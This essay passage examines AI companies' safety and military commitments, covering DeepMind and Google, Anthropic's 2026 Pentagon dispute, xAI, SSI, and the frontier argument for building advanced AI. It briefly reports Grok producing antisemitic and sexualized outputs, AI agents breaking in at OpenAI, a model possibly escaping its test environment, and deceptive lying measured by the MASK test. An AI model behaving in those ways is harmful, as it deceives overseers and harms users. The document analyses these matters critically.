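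DeepMind's founders attached two conditions to the company's sale to Google: a ban on military use and an ethics board. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. An anonymous source told Hodson that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it.

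The ban applied immediately to everything DeepMind made, while the board's main power would take effect only once AGI was invented. Mustafa Suleyman said in 2017 that the board was concerned with AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. OpenAI's pledge to assist a safer rival has a similar weakness, because it also depends on a future event.

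DeepMind also kept the board's membership secret. Hodson's sources said in 2019 that all three founders sat on it, so the board was partly overseeing its own members. It may have had the strong legal powers that one source described, but outsiders could not tell whether it had any real authority.

A more open body, a panel of nine outside experts, oversaw DeepMind's work with British hospitals. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and moved DeepMind's health team into it, and the panel closed. Because Google owned DeepMind, it could end this oversight by reorganizing the company, without breaking any promise.

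### The failed talks on independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure and a partly independent board. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, and the talks ended in 2021. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis on what he learned from the talks, from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026.

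Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone. He came to think this was unrealistic, because even a board set up for the purpose would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch", and a charter written years in advance would probably draw its lines in the wrong places. He decided to build trust within Google instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up.

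Hassabis reached this view after Google had rejected the alternative, so it may partly be his way of accepting a defeat. But the view has some merit, since OpenAI's board had every formal power in 2023 and still lost. The 2014 ban was also very broad, and would presumably have stopped DeepMind from helping an army defend its networks, a kind of work few people would object to.

Turner thinks Hassabis has it backwards. An executive who takes part in decisions faces the same hard choices under pressure as a board, but has shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company, and outsiders usually can't see what the executive did.

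In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of models that Google sells to businesses and governments. After the merger, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would have covered Google's most important AI product, so keeping the ban would have cost Google much more in lost sales.

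### Google's principles and their revision

Google adopted its own limits under pressure from employees. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles. The section "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

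Later that year Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, which it had published months earlier, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Giving up a chance at such a large contract is decent evidence that the principles constrained Google, though the missing certifications alone might have been enough to make it withdraw.

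DeepMind went further in 2018. The company, its three founders and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes him: "We're the same people who we were yesterday." That April, he gave Perrigo two main reasons for the change. He said that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that AI had become a commodity because anyone could download fairly good open models and use them for anything.

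The second reason is a fair argument for selling general-purpose models to armies, since refusing achieves little if the customer can download a similar model. It is a weaker argument for dropping the ban on weapons, which covered what Google itself would build. Hassabis said Google's specialized work would be in areas such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and the old bans would have allowed most of that.

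Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to pursue AGI. Hassabis said no, and that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text did include a similar test, but it also included the two bans, which applied regardless of the benefits. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

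The private condition of 2014 had apparently lapsed before Google openly revised its public principles. *Time* revealed in 2024 that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to Israel's military. With their letter that May, staff tried to hold the company to its earlier promises.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic never promised to avoid military work. Its chief executive begins *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He writes that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and that the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked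 to the Chinese Communist Party.

Anthropic refused two uses, for different reasons. Amodei thinks mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do this for the whole population.

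He objects to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thinks today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

These limits are narrow. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and does not object to lawful surveillance of foreigners. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion on the dispute, reports that Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for national security customers and kept only these two prohibitions.

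### The ultimatum

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

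Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the department had the right to choose other contractors, and offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

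Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on its product and the supplier reserves the right to limit how it is used.

The government's case is roughly that it should not have to depend on a supplier whose rules might get in the way of an essential operation, as Eastman (2026) puts it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative law blog. There is also a democratic argument, since Congress and elected officials decide what the military may do and Amodei was not elected. He accepts part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

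The argument justifies ending a contract, which Amodei did not dispute. It is a weaker justification for a designation that, according to him, the government had never before applied to an American company. Turner recounts that Hegseth at first claimed military contractors would have to stop using Claude altogether, then backed away from that claim. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

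### Two courts

Anthropic sued in March. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic did worse on September 25, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of national security risk the law covers. Judge Henderson dissented. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

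The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because a department can have a defensible security reason for dropping a supplier and also want to punish it for speaking up. But under the September ruling, a company that insists on limits risks more than losing the contract, unless the full court or the Supreme Court disagrees.

The dispute has affected other business too. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

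### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Google signed a contract for classified work in late April. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later described agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, as a "counterstatement" to the conflict with Anthropic. He said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

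| Company | Response | Limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused on February 26 | Contractual prohibitions |
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on February 27 | OpenAI says it protected the same limits; some analysts found wide loopholes |
| Google | Signed in late April | Says the AI "should not be used" this way without appropriate human oversight, and gives Google no veto |

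According to news reports that Turner quotes, Google's contract also requires the company to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters at the government's request.

Anthropic's terms would forbid a commander from using a model to find targets in drone video and order strikes with no person approving them. Under Google's terms, the commander's lawyers might argue that a general order issued the morning of the strikes was appropriate oversight, and Google could do nothing if they were wrong. If an officer instead approved each target after a three-second glance, Google's contract would have even less effect, and Anthropic's limit would probably allow the strikes too, because a person would still be involved.

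Limits of either kind are also hard to check. The military runs classified systems on networks cut off from the developer's, so Turner assumes that Google can't see how the military uses Gemini on them. He writes that Amodei still doesn't know whether Claude had any part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's contract gave military lawyers a clear rule, but Anthropic would mostly have had to trust them to follow it.

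### Protest inside Google

Google's employees had some influence on the negotiations before they lost. In February about 250 of them signed a petition organized by Turner, asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The *New York Times* reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because Google had dropped Project Maven in 2018. Google's reputation for giving in to its staff still affected the negotiations eight years later, although it made the Pentagon hesitate more than it did Google.

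Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. It would have required appropriate human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check compliance, and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. Dean would have appointed a seven-person body to review contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but they would have had to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Hassabis asked two senior policy officials to evaluate the proposal. They passed Turner to more junior staff and did not give an assessment before Google signed.

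More than 600 employees asked Pichai in April to refuse all classified work. Google signed anyway, and Turner resigned. He concludes that neither Dean nor Hassabis used their full leverage, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least one binding limit. This is a guess, as he admits about Dean, and it's possible that they pushed hard and lost. In Google's favor, Turner also reports that in February it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although the official reason was a lack of resources. So Google could still turn down military work without a written ban, at least when the project's purpose was obvious, but a contract for any lawful use doesn't specify the purposes in advance.

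Other employees left later in the year. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that research engineer Sofia Liguori left over current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other workers who had resigned or were unhappy.

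Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in London voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, Computer Weekly reports. In May they asked Google to recognize that union and another, Unite. They wanted Google to end US and Israeli military use of its AI and to restore the commitment it had scrapped in 2025. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that staff as a whole had not voted on unionizing. It declined the request but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

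After the talks went badly, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A union official said that management had treated the matter as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December 1 the organizers were preparing for an election covering about 1,200 people. The organizers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on automated killing. However, an employer that British law forces to recognize a union ordinarily has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could lose the vote and still refuse to discuss military contracts.

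### Who could drop the promise

DeepMind's founders got the promise of a ban on military use from Google, which then became the company's only shareholder. The founders could complain, resign or appeal to the loyalty of their researchers, but it's unclear whether anyone could have taken Google to court over the ban. At Anthropic, the decision in February was up to Amodei and a board that did not answer to a parent company.

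DeepMind could not keep its promise alone because it had a parent company. Independence doesn't explain why Anthropic kept its promise, since OpenAI had no parent company either and signed on the day of the deadline. Google was also more exposed to government pressure than Anthropic. Turner had warned colleagues that Google held many federal contracts and faced antitrust cases, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated that it had changed its principles in 2025 because it feared the administration would treat it badly.

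Neither company's limits were part of its founding story. DeepMind's came with the sale, more than three years after the company started, and a later transition of this kind can leave its own imprint. In 2021 Anthropic's founders talked about safety research and careful development, not military use. The objection to unreliable weapons follows fairly naturally from a concern with models that don't behave as intended, while the objection to surveillance owes more to Amodei's views on democracy. Anthropic already had both limits in its contracts when Hegseth made his demand, so it did not invent them to explain its refusal.

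It is harder to estimate how much Anthropic lost by refusing. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million, which is about 1.2 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The possible losses were much larger, because when Amodei refused, nobody knew whether every company that did business with the military would have to give up Claude. Anthropic also gained a reputation for standing firm that may well have attracted customers and recruits, and the dispute did not prevent a record stock offering in November.

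The comparison with OpenAI and Google makes Anthropic's refusal the best evidence that its stated values have changed a decision, though it doesn't show whether the founding story or Amodei's personal convictions were responsible. But on February 24, the day Hegseth delivered the ultimatum, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. A pause would have threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier. By refusing two military uses, the company lost customers and goodwill in Washington but could keep training models.

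## xAI and Safe Superintelligence, started by two of OpenAI's founders

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever both started new companies after leaving OpenAI. They made few promises like Anthropic's two military limits, which were specific enough for the Pentagon to object to, and mostly described the AI they wanted to build. Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and argued that its models would be safe because they would be curious about the universe, including people. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024 and said its only product would be a safe superintelligence.

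### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk gave an early version of the argument on Fox News in April 2023, when he was calling his project "TruthGPT". He said an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humanity is an interesting part of it. He compared this to humans, who he said respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them (The Decoder, 2023). At xAI's launch that July, he said he would train "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" models. In his view, such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that Mars is fascinating but far less so than humanity, according to a summary of the event in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*.

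Musk also explained why he was building AI despite being so worried about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him as saying that he had been reluctant to enter the field and would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

His safety argument works only if four things are true:

- xAI can train an AI to want understanding for its own sake.
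- The AI will still want this when it is much smarter than the people who trained it.
- It will learn more by keeping people around than by using the same resources in some other way.
- It will protect what it finds interesting.

The most common objection is that curiosity doesn't lead to protection. Dazed (2023) pointed out that people are very curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests and wiped out species. Chimpanzees are a poor example for Musk, because they are endangered and medical researchers spent decades infecting them with human diseases. Curiosity gave those researchers a reason to keep some chimpanzees alive, but not free or healthy.

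Musk also compared only a world with humanity and a world without it, but a superintelligence would have other options. It might design creatures that surprised it more than people do, or learn what it wanted about people from records, as people who love dinosaurs learn about them from bones. It might also need to keep very few people. Suppose, for illustration, that what it learns grows with the logarithm of the number of people it can study, because each additional person is a little less surprising than the last. A million people, or one in 8,000, would then provide ln(10⁶)/ln(8 × 10⁹), or about 61 percent, of what it could learn from all eight billion.

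It would also be hard to tell whether xAI had made an AI curious. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, observes that people mostly want the truth because it helps them make useful predictions. An AI with almost any goal would have the same reason to seek accurate beliefs, so it might look curious throughout training but lose interest in people once it had learned enough to achieve its goal.

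Musk was fairly modest about the idea. TechCentral quotes him as calling it "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint", and he preferred it to programming morality into the model. That preference has some merit, since a powerful AI might enforce its programmers' moral mistakes on everybody. An AI that told the truth about itself would also be easier to supervise. But Musk wanted to reduce the gap between what the AI thinks is true and what is true, and a model could close that gap completely while lying to its developers.

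### xAI's legal form and risk framework

In 2023 xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reports that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report. It apparently never published one. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a CNBC investigation, reports that xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to state records. An earlier version of Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was pending at the time.

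xAI did not announce the change. A year later, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the change in the state's records, accused xAI of having used the status for publicity. Its motive is hard to establish, but if Musk's own lawyer did not notice that the status had gone, it probably had little influence on the company's decisions. It was also easy to drop. OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general, while xAI only had to file a document.

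xAI's risk framework is more concrete. The company published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, then missed its own deadline for finishing it. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. It published the report and the finished framework in August.

The August framework set numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions about biological and chemical weapons that it was supposed to refuse. To reduce the risk of losing control of a model, xAI also required a lying rate below one half on a test called MASK. The test uses a model's answers to neutral questions to establish its beliefs, then measures how often the model contradicts them when pressured to say something else.

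This limit is the closest xAI came to turning Musk's founding story into a rule, and outsiders can check whether xAI meets it by running the test themselves. Musk wanted AI to be as truth-seeking as possible, but the limit would let xAI release a model that lied in 49 of 100 such tests. A limit this loose would rarely delay a product, so meeting it is weak evidence that the story constrained the company.

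### Grok's failures and the merger

Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X, so many people saw its failures.

| When | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects | Someone had changed its instructions without permission | Published the instructions and promised stricter review and constant monitoring |
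| July 2025 | Called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations | A faulty update made it echo extremist posts by users | Apologized and removed the update |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Altered photos of real women, and some children, to sexualize them at users' request | Musk said users who made illegal images would face the consequences | Limited image tools to paying users, then blocked such edits of real people |

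The July episode bears most directly on Musk's argument. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. This is close to what Musk had said he wanted from a truth-seeking AI, so the founding story seems to have influenced a product decision, though it made the product worse. Musk later complained that changing the instructions did not fix Grok because the problem was in the underlying model. The supplement cites this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they want it to have.

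Musk's plan requires xAI to give an AI a precise and lasting love of truth. If the company struggled to stop Grok from praising Hitler, it had not yet shown that it could do this much harder thing. This would be true even if, as Musk could reply, a chatbot with badly written instructions is not the superintelligence he described in 2023, and a failure lasting less than a day does not refute a long-term plan.

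xAI's founding story doesn't cover the danger of sexualized images, because wanting to understand the universe gives an engineer no guidance about what an image editor should refuse. xAI tightened its controls in stages, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Outside pressure explains those changes better than anything Musk said when he started the company.

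In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, which had bought X the year before. Musk said the main reason for the merger was to put data centers in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. When DeepMind's founders sold to Google, they bargained for safety conditions because they were giving up control. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so he had nobody to bargain with. It is unclear who inside SpaceX could hold back a model on safety grounds if Musk wanted to release it.

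### One goal and one product

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and led the OpenAI team that reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. His next company, Safe Superintelligence, would have no products to compete with safety research for chips. On its website, the company calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders wrote that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They also said their business model would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

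They did not explain how. Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that SSI had not revealed how it would pay its bills and earn investors a return, or whether it would cap their profits as OpenAI then did. The Information joked that its investors had to accept "the total absence of any business plan". That absence may itself have protected the company, because investors who accepted it had little reason to complain if there was no revenue the following year.

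In a September 2024 interview, reported in The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), Sutskever said that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence. Asked whether he would release an AI as smart as humans before then, he replied that the world would have changed so much by that point that it was difficult to offer a "definitive plan". He also expected the most important work on the safety of superintelligence to come after SSI had reached a new kind of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that safety would always be ahead. Perhaps he meant that researchers can't make a system safe in detail until they know how it works, but in that case SSI would have a new and powerful kind of AI for some time before it had done the most important safety work.

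### Money, departures and a softer plan

By the count in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025, at $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia were among the investors in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that June, and SSI refused. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and SSI's chief executive at the time, left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive, and the other founder, Daniel Levy, became president.

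Refusing to sell to Meta is decent evidence that the founders meant what they said about independence. They gave up a large and certain payment, and Meta would very likely have wanted their research for its products. They may also have refused because they expected SSI to be worth much more later.

Sutskever softened the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release", and describes this as hedging on the original promise. The Decoder reports one of his reasons, that people may need to see what AI can do before governments will regulate it. This is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which Sutskever's company had seemed to reject. He had left the question open in 2024, and releasing a superintelligence in stages could still mean releasing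 only one product, so the change does not quite break the promise. But the founding statement on SSI's website did not mention gradual release.

In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and access to its newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI still said it had one goal and one product.

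The following month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that SSI would launch its first model within days, but it did not. By November 14, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its first 29 months, according to FutureSearch (2026). By comparison, xAI had started offering Grok to users about four months after its launch event.

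By this comparison, SSI has kept its best-known promise and given up more than two years of possible revenue to do so. But it may have released no product because it had nothing good enough to sell. Sutskever also argues that a company without products can devote all its computing power to research, so waiting to release one may be the quickest way for a small laboratory to catch up with larger ones.

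### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether SSI has released a product, but not whether its safety is "ahead" of its capabilities, because the company has not said how it would measure either one. For outsiders to test that commitment, it would have to state what SSI would do and under what conditions. For example, SSI might commit to stopping a training run if a model tried to escape its test environment, and to letting outside evaluators confirm that it had stopped.

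Keeping models private also protects the public less than it seemed to in 2024. An unreleased prototype was mostly responsible for the OpenAI break-in. SSI could cause a similar accident without breaking its promise about products, and ten times the computing power would presumably increase that risk.

Rumors about SSI's research make its silence on procedures more worrying. Globes cites unnamed experts who think SSI has built a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, keep changing as it processes text. Existing models have fixed weights after training, so a developer can test the same system it later uses. If a model keeps learning, its behavior may drift after it has passed the tests. The same experts believe SSI has solved this problem, but nobody has published evidence that it has, or even that the model exists.

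Nvidia wrote that it invested after gaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, which it described as aimed at a "robustly aligned" AI. But it did not say what it had learned about safety, and it has a financial interest in SSI as a part-owner and chip supplier. FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety work while keeping other research private. Publishing that work would be the easiest way to let independent researchers judge whether SSI is making progress on safety.

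Sutskever could reasonably defend saying so little. Anthropic and Google both withdrew specific promises, and OpenAI reportedly failed to keep one, whereas he could say that he has avoided misleading anyone. He could also say that thresholds written years in advance tend to fit badly once the technology arrives, as Anthropic found.

This defense works better for Sutskever's interviews, where he admits he has no definitive plan, than for SSI's website. The website's "always remains ahead" is a more sweeping promise than anything in Anthropic's policy. SSI is unlikely to be caught breaking it, but only because nobody can tell what would count as a breach. Anthropic's pledge at least led the company to build safeguards, and critics could object when the wording changed.

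SSI could also make promises that don't depend on predicting the technology. It could name the person who can stop a training run, or say whether investors have any power over that decision. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether SSI is more careful than other developers or just more private.

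## The shared claim that safety requires building the most advanced AI

Sutskever and Musk disagree about what would make AI safe, but both decided they had to build very powerful AI themselves. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind came to the same conclusion, even though several of these people started their companies because they distrusted one of the others. They all accept the frontier argument that a developer concerned with safety must build the most advanced AI to influence how the technology develops.

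OpenAI put this claim most plainly in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, quotes Anthropic calling its position a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. In September 2026 Amodei added that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

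DeepMind's founders needed the argument less in 2010, when there was no leading laboratory to worry about. Hassabis adopted a version of it later, when he gave up on independence and decided to build trust within Google. He expected to have influence by staying close to the people who build and sell the technology, which is the frontier argument applied within one company. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes a document in which Google makes a broader claim, that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors".

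### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. The people who build it have a large influence on how it turns out.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.
4. This company does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

Suppose that all the existing companies are careless and a careful newcomer joins them. Let *d* be the chance of disaster if an existing company builds advanced AI first, *c* the chance if the newcomer does, and *p* the newcomer's chance of being first. Let *s* be the extra risk that the newcomer creates by leaving everyone less time. The newcomer lowers the overall risk only if *p*(*d* − *c*) is greater than *s*.

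### Whether somebody else would build it

Altman relied on the premise that AI would be developed anyway in his 2015 email to Musk about Google. Karpf (2026) disagrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling, because the companies that make it are hiring the researchers and buying the chips.

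The usual reply is that one company abstaining would change very little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recalls that tens of thousands of people signed and no laboratory paused. This is good evidence that an open letter won't stop AI development, but little evidence of what a law would do.

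Amodei's main concern is authoritarian states, which might keep developing advanced AI if democracies stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agrees that a global pause is out of reach without China. But Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to better access to computing power, and notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing. If so, governments have some means of slowing a rival that won't agree to stop. An agreement with China would have few precedents, but Amodei expects AI to be unprecedented too, so the lack of precedent doesn't rule one out. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei tries to be helpful while narrowing the range of actions that people will consider.

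The premise is a fairly strong guide to what one company can achieve by staying out, but a much weaker predictor of what governments could do together. Companies that lobby governments have some influence over whether they act together.

### How much the builder decides

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. OpenAI's experience supports his view for present-day models, since ChatGPT's ordinary controls made the model behind the 2026 break-in far less dangerous.

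It is less clear that this will hold for superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a superintelligent AI would pursue its own goals and that no laboratory is dealing seriously with the problem. If MIRI is right, it matters little which company builds superintelligence first.

People can also influence AI without building it. METR corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents broke in, and two attorneys general changed OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI may be right that advocacy alone would not be enough, but that does not mean every group worried about AI needs its own frontier model.

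Amodei answers, reasonably, that safety researchers need powerful models to study. He compares research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a good reason for researchers to have access to the best models, but not necessarily for their employer to compete in building them. Amodei himself wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" at every frontier company. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it in, so for now the companies that build the models largely decide who else has influence.

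### Who counts as careful

Felstead observes that every laboratory may think itself the most careful and therefore see no reason to stop. At most one of them can be right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. That is one person's judgment, but few people have worked at both companies.

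A defender of Anthropic can reply that the company only has to be better than its likely replacement, and that its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its six-week delay in training are evidence that it is. However, the replacement is hard to identify. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have kept losing arguments there. The right comparison is between the world in which they left OpenAI to found Anthropic and one in which they stayed, and nobody can observe the second.

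A company's carefulness can also change after it joins the race. OpenAI's founders presented it as the careful alternative to Google. Within about five years, several of its senior researchers had left to start Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful than OpenAI.

Karpf objects to a company judging this at all. Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell stock to the public. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want the leading competitor to police the industry.

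### Adding to the race

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each entered the race to build advanced AI claiming to be safer than the companies already in it. Even if each was right, its entry may have made the race worse.

Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build advanced AI first, with a 20 percent chance of disaster whichever wins. Careful companies then join one at a time, each with the same chance of winning as every other company. The chance of disaster is only 10 percent if a careful company wins, but each newcomer adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk by making everyone hurry.

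| Careful companies in the race | Chance that one of them wins | Risk before adding haste | Risk from haste | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 17.5% | 1.2% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 15.0% | 3.6% | 18.6% |

The third newcomer raises the total risk, even though it is as careful as the other two, because it increasingly replaces companies that were already careful.

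Suppose the third company's founders wrongly believe that the first two are careless. They see five careless rivals and give themselves a one-in-six chance of winning. By their figures, joining lowers the risk by about 1.7 points and adds only 1.2 through haste, so they join. Distrust among careful people can therefore bring more companies into the race. This is roughly how OpenAI's former staff and founders came to run three of its competitors. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much risk a new company adds through haste.

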